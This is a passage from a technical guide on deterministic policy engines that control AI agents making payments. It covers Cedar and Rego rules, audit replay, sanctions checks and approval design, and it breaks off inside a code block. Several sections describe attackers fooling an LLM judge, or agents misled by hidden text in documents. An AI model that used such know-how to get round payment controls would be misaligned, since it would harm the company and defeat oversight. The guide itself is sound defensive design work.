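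- Logic rules, written in a language called Answer Set Programming, state the conditions for a refusal, and a solver works out what follows from them.
- A conventional program, which they call the heuristic version, uses risk scores and thresholds.
- A language model reads the facts and the policy instructions and gives a decision.

Ravindran and Deochake tested 20 scenarios in which an agent wanted to use a tool. Some involved a single call, and others combined steps that were harmless separately, such as reading private data and then sending something over the network. All three versions decided all 20 correctly. When they removed the rules about combinations and about whether a tool's effects matched expectations, performance fell substantially. The content of the policy therefore mattered more in this test than the method of applying it.

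The tie is weak evidence that the methods are equally accurate. A method that erred in 14% of cases would still have about a 5% chance of getting 20 in a row right. The model also received facts the system had already extracted, so it had little chance to benefit from reading a conversation or be misled by one. Once the facts are extracted, the methods may differ little in accuracy, and the better reason for choosing rules is that their decisions are repeatable and easier to audit. Ravindran and Deochake prefer the logic rules for this reason.

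Repeatable rules can still be wrong. In a separate test, the logic rules decided which of 16 tools to admit before any agent used them. At best, they judged 14 correctly (88%), and they would make the same two mistakes on every run with the same facts. Adding evidence from the tools' source code exposed more dangerous behaviour but also made the rules block more harmless tools.

### Rules set the boundary, and a judge can tighten it

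The two approaches can be combined by requiring both to allow a payment. If the rules allow a set of payments *R* and the judge allows a set *J*, the system makes only the payments in *R* ∩ *J*. These all lie within *R*, so even an attacker who controls every verdict of the judge cannot get a payment through that the rules forbid.

In Cedar, a company could enforce this with a prohibition:

```
forbid (
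  principal,
  action == Action::"TransferMoney",
  resource
)
unless { context has judgeAllows && context.judgeAllows };
```

Under this rule, the engine refuses every transfer unless the enforcement point has supplied a favourable verdict from the judge. A favourable verdict only lifts this prohibition, so the payment must still satisfy all the other rules. If the company instead wrote a "permit" rule that allowed payment on the verdict alone, an attacker who fooled the judge could get money out that no other rule allowed.

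The German subsidiary has paid €15,000 today, so the guarantee is that at most another €35,000 could leave before tomorrow, even if the agent and judge were completely compromised. Each payment would be at most €20,000 and would go to an approved account. This assumes, as before, that the rules and records are correct and that no payment avoids the enforcement point. A fooled judge could still allow a payment for work that the company had rejected, because the rules allow it too.

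The order also doesn't protect legitimate payments from a mistaken judge, and an attacker might even write text to make the judge refuse them. If the judge objects to a payment that the rules allowed, it is usually better to hold the payment for a person, who can release it, than to refuse it outright. But when a rule holds a payment, for example because the bank account changed two days ago, the judge's approval must not replace the person's.

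The company also has to decide what happens when the judge is unavailable. Google's sample configuration blocks the request, while the version of PolicyGuard in TACT-Bench lets it through. Neither choice would allow a payment that breaks the rules, but if the request is let through, an attacker who can overload the judge only has to get past the rules.

The competing products mostly agree on this order. Google says its semantic policies add to existing access controls and do not override them, Sapien's questions can only narrow its policies, and WorkOS says a model may flag or propose an action but must never approve one. They differ more on how much to leave to the judge. Google offers plain-English rules even for dollar limits, while Sapien tells the model that writes its policies to use code wherever code can do the check. Sapien's approach is better for payments because the company can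 guarantee every condition it moves into the fixed rules.

WorkOS adds that the log should record whether a refusal came from the model or the policy, because an auditor can reliably reproduce only the policy's decision.

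## What makes a policy decision repeatable

A policy engine gives the same answer twice only if everything that affects the answer is the same both times. This can be written as a function:

*d* = *f*(*r*, *P*, *s*)

Here *d* is the decision, *r* is the request (the tool call), *P* is the set of rules and *s* is the snapshot, a fixed, recorded copy of the facts. The function *f* is the engine's procedure for reaching a decision from them. The engine is deterministic if *r*, *P* and *s* alone determine *d*. If the engine also checks a clock or fetches a web page while it decides, it has a hidden fourth input. A model judge also has one, because its verdicts can vary by chance.

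### How Cedar combines its rules

Cedar evaluates each rule separately against the request and the facts. It joins the rule's scope and conditions into one logical expression, which normally comes out true or false. Let *F* be the set of "forbid" rules that come out true and *A* the set of "permit" rules that come out true. Then

*f*(*r*, *P*, *s*) = allow if *F* = ∅ and *A* ≠ ∅, and deny otherwise.

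Cutler and colleagues call Cedar deterministic in this sense and add that it always reaches a decision. Both properties come from features the language leaves out. Cedar has no general loops, so a rule is an expression of fixed length that the engine must eventually finish evaluating. A very long rule can still take a while, and Cedar's security documentation recommends limiting rule length if outsiders can submit rules.

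Cedar's rules also have no side effects. Evaluating one rule changes nothing that another rule can read, and no rule can open a file or contact a network. A rule therefore gives the same result whether the engine evaluates it first or last. The final step only checks whether *F* and *A* are empty, which doesn't depend on the order either.

Many firewalls instead use a first-match list, in which the engine goes down the rules and obeys the first one that applies. Suppose a payment list has these two rules:

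1. Allow payments of up to €20,000.
2. Refuse payments to blocked suppliers.

If the agent proposes to pay €5,000 to a blocked supplier, the engine allows it at rule 1 and never reaches rule 2. If the rules are swapped, the engine refuses the payment. A first-match list is still deterministic as long as *P* includes the order. But merging two lists or adding a rule at the bottom can produce unexpected decisions, even when each rule is correct on its own. Settings can also change the decision. NVIDIA's *How authorization requests are evaluated* covers a permission service in which a configured priority determines whether a permission or a prohibition takes precedence, so that setting belongs in *P* as well.

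### What the proofs cover

Cedar's developers proved several of these properties in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, list seven results:

- Forbid overrides permit.
- The engine denies by default.
- If the engine allows a request, some permission matched it.
- Neither the order of the rules nor duplicate rules affect the decision.
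- For speed, Cedar evaluates only the rules whose scope could apply to the request. This gives the same decision as evaluating all of them.
- A rule that passes Cedar's validator, a tool that checks rules before use, never causes a type error, such as comparing a name with a number. This assumes that the request has the expected form.
- Cedar's functions always finish.

The proofs are about a model of Cedar written in Lean, but companies run a separate program written in Rust. The part of the model that evaluates rules and makes decisions is 897 lines long, and the corresponding Rust code is 4,877 lines. To check that the two agree, the developers run millions of randomly generated combinations of rules, facts and requests through both. They do this every day, for six hours per test.

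Random testing found 21 bugs, six of them by comparing the model's decisions with the Rust program's. Work on the proofs found another four, all in the validator. The Lean model leaves out the parser, the code that reads the text of a rule, and tests found six bugs there. Cedar's determinism is therefore proved for the design and extensively tested for the software. That is much more evidence than most business software has, but it doesn't prove that the running program always follows the formula above.

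### When a rule causes an error

Besides true and false, evaluating a Cedar rule can produce an error. Suppose the company checks suppliers against a sanctions list and has this rule:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"TransferMoney",
  resource
)
when { context.supplierIsSanctioned };
```

Under this rule, nobody may transfer money when the supplier is under sanctions. The enforcement point gets the answer from a screening service and adds it to the request. One afternoon the service doesn't respond, and the enforcement point sends the Mexican payment to the engine without the field. The engine then does the following:

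1. It evaluates the prohibition, can't find "supplierIsSanctioned" and records an error.
2. It skips the prohibition and continues as if the rule did not exist.
3. It evaluates the permission for payments of up to €20,000, which matches.
4. It finds a matching permission and no matching prohibition, so it allows the payment.

This decision is repeatable, because the engine will allow an unscreened payment every time the field is missing. The prohibition on blocked suppliers in the first section has the same weakness. *Cedar: Avoiding the cracks* (2023), a post on the blog One Cloud Please, describes a similar case, in which a rule is meant to block connections to an administrator's endpoint from outside the administrators' network. The application omits the network field for outside connections instead of setting it to false, so the prohibition fails and a broad permission lets everybody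 in.

According to Cedar's documentation on authorization, its designers considered denying a request whenever any rule caused an error. They decided against it because an application that worked with 100 rules might refuse everything if somebody added a faulty 101st. In the source code of Cedar 4.11.0, skipping the rule that caused the error is still the only way of handling errors.

The reason makes sense for a photo-sharing site, where one bad rule could lock out every user. It is weaker for payments, since a company can send a delayed payment tomorrow but may never recover one it should not have made. Cedar returns a list of the rules that failed along with its decision, so the enforcement point can refuse or hold a payment if any rule failed. For payments, this is probably worth the occasional stoppage.

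The company can also make the permission depend on the screening, because a skipped permission, like a forgotten one, can only block a payment.

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
  action == Action::"TransferMoney",
  resource == Account::"operating-account"
)
when {
  context.amountInEuros <= 20000 &&
  context has sanctionsResult &&
  context.sanctionsResult == "clear"
};
```

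Under this rule, the agent may pay up to €20,000 only if a completed screening has cleared the supplier. The word "has" tests whether the field exists. If it doesn't, the condition is false and the engine refuses the payment, unless another permission that doesn't mention screening allows it. To prevent this, the company can forbid every transfer "unless" the result is present and clear, as the earlier rule does for the judge's verdict.

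### What a schema catches

A schema declares which fields each kind of request contains, what type of value each field holds and which fields are optional. If the schema marks "supplierIsSanctioned" as optional, the validator rejects the original prohibition because it reads the field without checking that it exists. The obvious correction would be this:

```
when { context has supplierIsSanctioned && context.supplierIsSanctioned }
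```

The corrected rule passes validation but is slightly less safe than the original. If the field is missing, the condition is false, so the prohibition doesn't apply and the payment still goes through, now without an error that the enforcement point could detect.

If the schema marks the field as required, the validator treats the field as always present and accepts the original rule. The engine does not check that the field is present when it makes a decision. According to Cedar's documentation on validation, the application is responsible for sending well-formed requests, though Cedar provides separate tools to check them. If the enforcement point runs such a check and refuses any request that fails, it stops the unscreened payment before the engine evaluates any rules.

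Validation can also catch errors that appear only in rare cases. *Avoiding the cracks* gives another example, in which a rule lets people log in from the main site or, in an emergency, from anywhere with a special account. The rule contains a misspelled field name for the special account. Cedar doesn't evaluate the second half of an "or" when the first half is true, so the rule works every day from the main site and fails in the emergency. A test from the main site would miss the mistake, but the validator finds it.

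Rules can still cause errors when they and the request are valid. If a prohibition adds two amounts and the sum is too large for Cedar's 64-bit whole numbers, the rule causes an error and Cedar skips it. Cedar also skips a rule that needs a detail about a supplier if the application has provided no data on that supplier. The enforcement point should therefore still check the list of failed rules.

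### The exchange rate

The exchange rate is the easiest fact to overlook in the Mexican payment. At 0.92, the invoice comes to €19,780 and passes. If the payment is delayed and the agent proposes it again three weeks later, when the rate is 0.94, the invoice comes to €20,210 and the engine refuses it. The engine is still deterministic, because only the snapshot has changed. The decision changes at a rate of 20,000/21,500, or about 0.9302.

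If an auditor reruns the first decision with the later rate, the engine will refuse the payment, and the auditor may conclude that it originally allowed a payment above the limit. Rerunning the decision with the recorded rate gives the original answer.

The written policy also has to name the source of the exchange rate, because banks and central banks publish slightly different rates. If the agent could choose between two sources, it could use whichever brought the invoice under the limit.

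If the engine escalates the payment on Tuesday and the finance director approves it on Thursday, the facts may have changed in between. For the €20,000 limit, a company could reasonably keep Tuesday's exchange rate, so that an approved payment doesn't fail because the dollar rose. But it shouldn't rely on Tuesday's sanctions result for a payment on Thursday. It is safer to evaluate the rules again before the money leaves, with fresh facts and a second record.

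### Rules that look up their own facts

In Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, a rule can get outside data during evaluation. The function `time.now_ns` reads the clock, and `http.send` sends a request over the network and returns the response. Open Policy Agent's *time-now-ns-twice*, a page about a common programming mistake, describes these functions as non-deterministic. For example, a rule that rejects expired login tokens can accept a token at noon and reject the same token a minute later.

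Open Policy Agent keeps values such as the time fixed within one evaluation. It reads the clock once at the start, and every call to `time.now_ns` returns that time. A common mistake is to time some work by calling `time.now_ns` before and after it, which always gives zero. If a rule sends the same network request twice during the evaluation, it gets the same response both times.

If a policy engine reads the clock more than once during a decision, a rule that runs at midnight could use Monday's date for one condition and Tuesday's for another. In OASIS's *another small time/date issue*, a 2003 message about the draft XACML standard, a contributor pointed out that the draft didn't specify how to handle this, so two engines could behave differently. The contributor asked for a clear rule but doubted that the difference would ever cause a problem. HashiCorp's *Import* documents a precaution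 against this in Sentinel, the company's policy language.

The company has to record what a rule's functions returned if an auditor is to repeat the decision a month later, because values fixed within one evaluation can change in the next. Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* describes a field, `nd_builtin_cache`, that holds each call to a non-deterministic function together with its result. The auditor can then supply the recorded results in place of live ones. Styra's *Preview API* documents a service that accepts the old request, data, rules and function results together. The service can also exclude the rules and data now in use, so the auditor doesn't accidentally mix old rules with new ones.

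However, the log may be incomplete. If an entry is too large to upload, Open Policy Agent drops the recorded function results and keeps the rest. Network responses are the most likely cause, because their size has no fixed limit. If a rule downloads a whole sanctions list, the log could lose the fact that the decision depended on. A company can also configure the log to hide sensitive fields, omit some decisions or limit the number of entries per second. The log lists which fields were hidden, but an auditor can't repeat a decision that depended on them without a fuller copy kept elsewhere.

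Cedar avoids the problem by having no function for the current time, according to Cedar's *datetime extension*, so the application has to pass the time in with the request. For AgentCore Policy, AWS supplies it as `context.system.now`, according to the Chinese edition of its documentation, *時間型政策支援*. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, passes in the hour and the number of calls made so far. Running totals, such as the €15,000 already paid today, can reach the engine the same way.

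This makes replay simpler, because a Cedar rule can't depend on anything that the application didn't supply. But the application's developers have to know beforehand which facts the rules will need. Cedar's documentation on level validation warns that leaving out data can change a decision, sometimes without an error. For example, a prohibition might test whether the supplier is "in" the group of blocked suppliers. If the enforcement point doesn't supply the supplier's group memberships, the test is false, so the prohibition has no effect and the list of failed rules stays empty.

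### Exact amounts and names

Computers often store fractions in binary floating point, which can't represent many ordinary decimal numbers exactly. HashiCorp gives 1.1 and 2.2 as examples and recommends a decimal type when exactness matters. The rounding error can also depend on the order in which numbers are added. In the usual 64-bit format, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives slightly more than 0.6, but adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. If a database returned the same day's payments in a different order, a total exactly at the limit could pass one check and fail the next.

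Cedar has whole numbers and exact decimals but no floating-point numbers. The simplified rules above compare whole euros, so they would allow a payment of €20,000.16 if the enforcement point dropped the cents. Counting in cents is the easiest approach, and makes the limit 2,000,000 and the invoice 1,978,000.

The conversion has to happen before the engine receives the amount, at least in the version of Cedar that Cutler and colleagues describe, because a rule there can multiply a number only by a constant. The company therefore has to decide how to round. If the published rate is 0.93024, the invoice comes to €20,000.16, which is above the limit. But Cedar's decimals have at most four digits after the point, so a programmer might round the rate to 0.9302. The invoice would then come to €19,999.30, and the engine would allow it. Either method is repeatable, but an auditor who uses the other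 one would get a different answer.

Cedar treats two pieces of text as equal only if every character is the same, so an account number with spaces doesn't match the same number without them. This mismatch holds up a legitimate payment if the account is on an allow-list, and lets a forbidden one through if the account is on a blocklist. The enforcement point should therefore convert identifiers to one standard form before it calls the engine. Some differences are invisible to a person, such as the Latin and Cyrillic letters "a", which can look identical. Cedar's validator warns when text in a rule mixes the two alphabets, but it doesn't check text that arrives later, such as an account name on an invoice.

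Identifiers should also be permanent. If a rule refers to the user "jane" and she leaves, a new employee who gets the same username also gets her permissions. Reusing a supplier number causes the same problem, and old records may also seem to refer to the new supplier. Cedar's documentation recommends long, unique identifiers that are never reused.

Even a date can be ambiguous. AgentCore Policy uses Coordinated Universal Time, which is an hour behind Germany in winter, so at half past midnight on 1 February in Germany, the engine's date is still 31 January.

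### What an auditor needs to repeat a decision

For the Mexican invoice, a complete record would contain the following:

| Part | What to keep | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Request (*r*) | The tool call as the agent made it and as the engine received it | $21,500 from the operating account to the supplier's account number |
| Rules (*P*) | The exact rules and schema, with any order or priority setting | The rules in force that day, including the €20,000 limit |
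| Facts (*s*) | Every value supplied or looked up, with its source and time | The rate of 0.92, the €15,000 already paid, the date the account changed, the sanctions result and the versions of the supplier and sanctions lists |
| Procedure (*f*) | The engine, its version and the method of conversion and rounding | For example, Cedar 4.11.0, with the amount rounded to the nearest cent |
| Decision (*d*) | The result, the rules that determined it and any errors | Held because the account had changed, with the name of the person who later released it |

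A new version of the engine may change *f* by fixing a bug or treating an unusual value differently. People are most likely to forget the engine's version because *f* looks like the one part that never changes. A schema change may also make a previously valid rule cause errors, and Cedar will then skip that rule.

A version number is useful only if the company keeps that version. Open Policy Agent's log records the revision of the rules, but an auditor can't use it to recover the rules if somebody has overwritten the files. The company also needs to keep past versions of the supplier list. If the record contains only "approved: yes" and the list has changed since, the auditor can repeat the engine's last step but can't check whether the supplier was on the list at the time.

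Replay can also test a change before it takes effect. Styra's management software also runs a recorded request against the current rules, so people can compare the two answers. A company that wants to lower its limit to €15,000 could run last month's payments through the new rule and count how many legitimate ones it would have stopped. The software also sets a variable that marks the evaluation as a replay. A rule that uses this variable could make a different decision in replay than it did live, so rules for payments should probably ignore it.

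A successful replay confirms that the recorded rules and facts lead to the recorded decision. If somebody typed the limit as €200,000 instead of €20,000, the engine would allow a payment of €150,000, and every replay would confirm that the rules allowed it. The company can find such a mistake only by comparing the rule with what it meant to write. After correcting the limit, it can rerun the recorded requests to identify every payment that the wrong limit allowed, but only after the money has been sent.

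## The checks a payment policy needs

Each check in a payment policy tests whether one fact about the proposed payment meets a condition. The engine must get that fact from a record the agent can't change. The policy must also specify what happens if the fact is missing or doesn't meet the condition.

The engine can refuse a payment or hold it for a person to review. It should refuse when nobody ought to approve the payment as it stands, for example because the company has blocked the supplier. It should hold when a person could check something the engine can't, such as whether the supplier really changed banks. It should usually also hold a payment when a fact is missing, because a database failure isn't evidence against the invoice. But holds should be rare enough that approvers still read them.

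### The agent, the supplier and the invoice

Several of these checks use the vendor file, the company's register of its suppliers and their bank accounts.

| Question | Fact and trusted source | Condition | On failure | If missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May the agent do this task? | Task record in the workflow system | An authorised employee assigned the task, and it covers this kind of payment | Refuse | Refuse |
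| Is the payee an approved supplier? | Vendor file | The supplier's entry is active | Refuse | Refuse |
| Does the account belong to the supplier? | Vendor file | The account number is identical | Refuse | Refuse |
| If the account changed, has anyone confirmed it? | Change log of the vendor file | A second employee confirmed the current number with the supplier | Hold | Hold |
| Did the company order and receive the goods? | Purchase order and delivery record in the purchasing system | Quantities and prices agree with the invoice | Hold | Hold |
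| Has the company already paid? | Payment ledger | No completed or pending payment for this invoice | Refuse | Hold |

The agent's mandate is the authority the company gives it for a task. A valid login doesn't establish that authority. Gong (2026) points out in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that an agent may rely on other software and agents, so every step with a financial effect has to stay within the mandate.

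*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contains a Rego policy that limits an agent's authority to a single task. The task number in the agent's credentials must match the one in the record of delegation, and the credentials last at most 900 seconds. The policy also blocks irreversible actions if the instruction came from a document the agent read. This precaution is sensible, but it depends on knowing where an instruction came from, and a language model mixes its sources. For invoices, checking that the payment matches an order and an approved supplier is more reliable.

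The two account checks stop different frauds. Comparing the account number with the vendor file stops an agent misled by hidden text. If a forged letter has already led a clerk to change the file, only the confirmation check helps, and it should be a call to the supplier's old phone number.

A company could instead hold payments for a fixed period after a change, say 30 days, but an attacker can wait. If the supplier invoices every six weeks, the first payment to the forged account might fall due after the hold ends.

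The purchasing system compares each invoice with the order and the delivery record. Suppose the subsidiary ordered 100 machine parts at $215 each and the supplier billed $21,500. If only 90 parts arrived, the subsidiary owes $19,350, and the engine should hold the payment. Services often have no delivery record, so someone has to confirm that the work was done. The company may also allow small differences so that a few cents of rounding doesn't hold up an invoice.

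An agent may pay twice because it repeats a tool call whose response never arrived, or because the supplier sends the same invoice twice. An idempotency key is an identifier that marks repeated requests as the same request. One of the policies that Uchibeke tested in APort Vault required such a key. The key solves only the first problem, because an agent that treats the second copy of an invoice as a new task will probably create a new key. The engine therefore also has to look up the supplier and invoice number in the ledger. "INV-1047" and "1047" may be the same invoice, so a similar number with the same amount is a good reason to hold the payment.

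### The amount

To apply a €20,000 limit, the enforcement point converts the amount in the tool call to euros at the treasury's recorded exchange rate. The engine refuses the payment if the result exceeds the limit, and holds it if there is no current rate.

The agent can make a payment above the approval threshold if a person releases it, but an employee has to use the ordinary process for any payment above the limit. A company might let the agent pay up to €5,000 alone and require one approver up to €20,000. The German subsidiary has no lower threshold, so the amount of the Mexican invoice doesn't trigger an approval.

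If the limit applies only to individual tool calls, the agent could pay a €30,000 invoice in two halves. The engine can prevent this by also comparing the full invoice with the limit. This doesn't catch several separate invoices, so the company also limits the daily total.

### An approval covers one payment

The person who approves a payment must not be the one who requested it. The enforcement point has to take both identities from the employees' own logins, because the agent could put any name in a tool call. A clerk who entered a change to the payee's bank account shouldn't approve the payment either.

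If an approval records only "invoice approved", the agent can still change the account number afterwards. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) presents a method for planning how organisations use agents and applies it to a fictional bank whose assistant pays customers' bills. In this example, each approval covers one combination of customer, bank entity, account, payee, amount, currency and execution date, and changing any of these requires a new approval.

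For the subsidiary, the process could work like this:

1. The enforcement point records the payment's details from the tool call and the company's own records.
2. The approver sees those details in a system that the agent can't write to, along with the reason for the hold.
3. The system stores the approval together with the exact details.
4. Just before payment, the enforcement point compares the details again and runs the policy with fresh facts.
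5. It marks the approval as used and sends the payment.

If the system crashes between the two actions in step 5, the supplier has to wait for its money. If the actions were reversed, a crash between them could allow the same approval to release a second payment. When the bank's response is lost, Cuneo and colleagues require the system to find out whether the payment went through before anyone tries again.

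An approval may have to lapse even if the payment's details stay the same. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), someone approves an invoice and the company then blocks the supplier. The proposed system ties each approval to the state of the records as well as the payment's details, so blocking the supplier invalidates the approval. A company has to choose which records count. It can leave out the exchange rate, but not the supplier's status or sanctions result.

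In scripted tests with simulated approvers, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that altered details and reused approvals never got past designs that tie the approval to its effect. Such designs protect the approver's decision, but they do not help if the approver saw and accepted an attacker's account number.

### Countries, names and owners

The engine needs the countries of the payer, the payee and their banks. The supplier's country is in the vendor file, and the fifth and sixth letters of a bank's international identifier give the bank's country. The engine should refuse a payment involving a country under a full embargo and hold one involving any other country outside the company's list. It should also hold a payment if a Mexican supplier's account has moved to a third country, although there may be a good reason for the change.

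Sanctions are harder to check because names vary. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes lists of blocked persons, meaning people and organisations whose property others must freeze. OFAC's *How does Sanctions List Search work?* (2021) explains that its search tool compares names by their characters and sound. The tool scores each result, with 100 for an exact match and lower numbers for possible ones.

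One of the tool's methods is Jaro-Winkler similarity. For two names of lengths *a* and *b*, the calculation starts with

*J* = ⅓ (*m*/*a* + *m*/*b* + (*m* − *t*)/*m*)

Here *m* is the number of letters that the names share in roughly the same positions, and *t* is half the number of those letters that are out of order. The method then adds a bonus for up to four identical opening letters:

*JW* = *J* + 0.1ℓ(1 − *J*)

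where ℓ is the number of those letters. "Gomez" and "Gomes" share four letters in order, so *J* is about 0.867 and *JW* is 0.92. Soundex, which compares names by sound, gives both names the same code, G520.

The calculation is deterministic, but the company still has to choose the score at which it holds a payment. A low threshold holds payments involving innocent people called Gomez, while a high one may miss an unusual spelling of a listed name. Scores can also change when the matching software changes. OFAC added a new algorithm to its tool in an upgrade that began in late 2020 and advised users to repeat their tests because results might differ. The audit record therefore needs the version of the matching software as well as the date of the list.

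The engine should hold a payment when a party to it nearly matches an entry on a sanctions list. OFAC's *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* warns that software flags some transactions that have nothing to do with OFAC's targets, and it calls human intervention "critical". A person can compare addresses and other details. If the match is confirmed, the engine should refuse the payment and alert the compliance department, because the law also requires freezing the blocked person's property and reporting it to OFAC if the property is in the United States or a US person controls it.

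Even a perfect name search can miss a blocked company. Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, as the law firm Davis Polk describes it, a company counts as blocked if blocked persons together own at least 50% of it, directly or indirectly. If *B* is the set of blocked owners and *s*<sub>i</sub> is the share of owner *i*, the condition is

Σ<sub>i∈B</sub> *s*<sub>i</sub> ≥ 50%

Suppose one blocked person owns 30% of the Mexican supplier and another owns 25%. Neither has a majority and the supplier isn't on any list, but their shares add up to 55%, so the supplier is blocked.

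The engine should check ownership at each level of a chain of companies, because multiplying the shares along the chain can miss a blocked supplier. If a blocked person owns 50% of a holding company, the holding company is blocked. If the holding company then owns 50% of the supplier, the supplier is blocked too, even though the person's indirect share is only 25%. The engine needs ownership data from company registers or a screening service, and it should hold the payment if the data are incomplete.

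The sum can also miss a blocked person's interest. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) warns that blocked persons sometimes give up property only on paper. In one case, the Russian billionaire Vladimir Potanin transferred a company to four foundations for his minor children. OFAC concluded that he still had an interest and stopped the foundations' money from moving through US banks before it had listed the foundations. A calculation that counted only listed owners would have found no blocked share.

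Warning signs include a transfer to a relative, a transfer close to the date of the sanctions, and a blocked person's continued involvement. OFAC says that no factor or combination of factors is decisive. Davis Polk sees a tension between this approach and the bright-line 50 Percent Rule. With fixed rules, the engine can still add up blocked persons' shares and detect that one of them recently sold some, but a specialist has to decide whether the sale was genuine. The engine should refuse the payment if the blocked shares total 50% or more, and hold it for review if a blocked person has a smaller interest or recently had one.

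### Duties of the bank and of the company

The company can't leave all of these checks to its bank, because the law gives them different duties.

| Subject | The bank | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Must not process forbidden payments, and must freeze blocked property where the law requires it | Must not make forbidden payments, whatever the bank does |
| Information sent with a transfer | Must send the required details of payer and payee | Supplies correct details |
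| Payee verification in the EU | Must compare the payee's name with the account and warn the customer | Decides what to do about a mismatch |
| Customer authentication in the EU | Must verify the customer, with some exceptions | Keeps the means of authentication away from the agent |

US sanctions apply mainly to US persons, but OFAC notes that some prohibitions also cover others. A lawyer would have to determine whether the German subsidiary must apply a particular US rule. The subsidiary has to follow EU sanctions in any case, and a dollar payment will usually pass through a US bank that applies US rules.

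For a transfer from the EU to Mexico, EU law requires the payer's bank to send the payer's name, account number and other identifying details, along with the payee's name and account number. The company's engine should hold a payment that is missing any of these details, since a bank may otherwise stop it on the way.

Payee verification would help check a changed account. Banks in the euro area have had to offer it for euro transfers since October 2025, but the Mexican payment is in dollars. An EU reform would extend the free service to all credit transfers, according to Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026). The EU published the agreed texts on 23 April 2026, before their formal adoption. PwC expects the rules to apply 27 months after the reform enters into force, so no earlier than the second half of 2028. Even then, EU law can't make a Mexican bank answer a verification request, so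 the phone call will still be needed.

Under PSD2, the EU's current payment services directive, the payer's bank generally has to authenticate the customer for an online payment and link the authentication to the amount and the payee. EU rules allow exceptions for some secure corporate payment systems, and if the subsidiary's bank uses one, the company's own approval may be the only time a person sees the payment. If the bank does require authentication, the agent shouldn't hold the code or device for it, because successful authentication would then no longer show that a person had agreed.

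### AESP's eight checks

Wang (2026), in *AESP*, proposes a policy engine for agents that pay with crypto-assets. The owner can give an agent several policies. For each policy, the engine checks the following in order:

1. The amount is within the limit for one payment.
2. The time is within the permitted hours.
3. The recipient's address is on the allow-list.
4. The blockchain is on the allow-list.
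5. The type of operation is on the allow-list.
6. If the policy requires review of a first payment, the agent has already made a payment under this policy.
7. Enough money will remain in the account.
8. The payment fits within the daily, weekly and monthly budgets.

The engine approves a payment if it passes all eight checks in at least one policy. Otherwise, the engine sends the request to the owner, who by default has 30 minutes to answer.

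Let *A*(*π*) be the set of payments that pass policy *π*. With policies *π*<sub>1</sub> to *π*<sub>n</sub>, the agent can make any payment in

*A*(*π*<sub>1</sub>) ∪ *A*(*π*<sub>2</sub>) ∪ … ∪ *A*(*π*<sub>n</sub>)

without asking. Adding a policy adds another set to the union. This can make the union larger or leave it unchanged, but it can't remove a payment.

Suppose the subsidiary already has a policy that permits payments of up to €20,000 to any approved supplier. After a fraud warning, the treasurer adds one that permits only up to €5,000 to the Mexican supplier. The €19,780 payment fails the new policy but passes the old one, so the engine approves it. The treasurer has to edit the old policy to impose the lower limit. In Cedar, the treasurer could add one "forbid" rule instead.

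Wang chose this design so that an owner can grant narrow powers, such as a spending limit for one supplier. He makes the owner responsible for avoiding broad policies. The owner has to sign every policy and confirm changes that give the agent more authority. Raising a budget, for example, requires a fingerprint or face scan. The signature proves that the owner accepted the policy, but the owner may not have noticed how it combines with the others.

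Some checks are weaker than their names suggest. An empty allow-list allows any recipient. The first-payment check tests only whether the agent has paid anyone under the policy, so after one payment it no longer protects against a new account. AESP requires the owner to confirm a new address when it is added to the list, but if the owner confirms it because of a forged letter, later payments to that address go through.

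AESP also keeps a separate limit for each asset and never converts between them, which avoids disputes about exchange rates. But an agent with limits of €20,000 and $20,000 could spend both, and the engine would hold the $21,500 invoice even though it is worth less than €20,000. For the subsidiary, a converted limit fits the written policy better.

AESP reads the amount and recipient from the transaction it is about to sign, rather than from the agent's description. This is worth copying because it ensures that the approved payment and the executed payment are the same.

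Wang has not yet reported results. He aims for the checks to automatically block at least 90% of unauthorised requests, while blocking or holding no more than 5% of legitimate ones. The full system sends every failed request to the owner instead of blocking it, so only a version that discards failed requests could meet the first target. About 950 of the 1,000 planned attacks are designed to break one of the eight conditions, so the test will show whether the software applies its checks correctly, but not whether a company needs other checks. None of the eight would detect a duplicate invoice or an undelivered order.

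### The retail-banking Policy Card

Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, proposes a standard file that lists what an agent may do, when it must ask and what evidence it has to keep. His example for a British bank's payment agent includes three rules:

- **Allow** a payment of up to 2,000 if the customer has passed identity checks, the risk score is below 0.70, the device is trusted enough, there is no sanctions hit and the customer has paid this recipient before.
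- **Escalate** if the risk score is at least 0.70, the device is not trusted enough, the locations don't match, the recipient is new and the amount is at least 1,000, or the screening score is from 0.6 up to but not including 0.8.
- **Deny** if the identity checks have not succeeded, there is a sanctions hit, the account is suspected of laundering money or a tampering check has failed.

The Card has an advantage over AESP in that some payments are forbidden outright, with no request to a person. But the three rules don't divide all payments neatly between them. If every value not mentioned is favourable, these cases cause trouble:

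| Payment | Matching rules |
|---|---|
| 500 to a new recipient | None |
| 2,500 to a known recipient | None |
| 500 to a known recipient with a screening score of 0.7 | Allow and escalate |
| 500 to a known recipient with a screening score of 0.9, but no recorded sanctions hit | Allow |

Under default deny, the engine would refuse the first two payments, although the bank probably wants a person to review them. The third needs a rule that escalation overrides permission. The fourth is the most dangerous because, if the screening software doesn't use 0.8 as its threshold for recording a hit, as it presumably should, the stronger match goes through while the weaker one may be held. The complete Card may contain rules for these cases, and a designer can find such cases by testing values on both sides of every threshold.

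Mavračić also sets a target of at most 1% of payment attempts violating the policy over 30 days. This would allow 10,000 violations at a bank that handles a million payments a month, though some, such as paying a sanctioned party, trigger an immediate review. A target above zero might make sense if the agent applied the Card itself, as in one of the arrangements he describes. If the enforcement point is outside the agent, even one violation means that something has failed.

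### A policy in code

The checks above can be combined into a policy that gives every payment request exactly one outcome. This policy is easier to write in Rego, because Cedar can't return "escalate".

```
package payments

default decision := "deny"
decision := "allow" if { count(deny) == 0; released }
decision := "escalate" if { count(deny) == 0; not released }

released if count(hold) == 0
released if valid_approval

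deny contains "no mandate" if not input.task.covers_payment == true
deny contains "supplier not approved" if not input.supplier.active == true
deny contains "wrong account" if not input.payment.account == input.supplier.account
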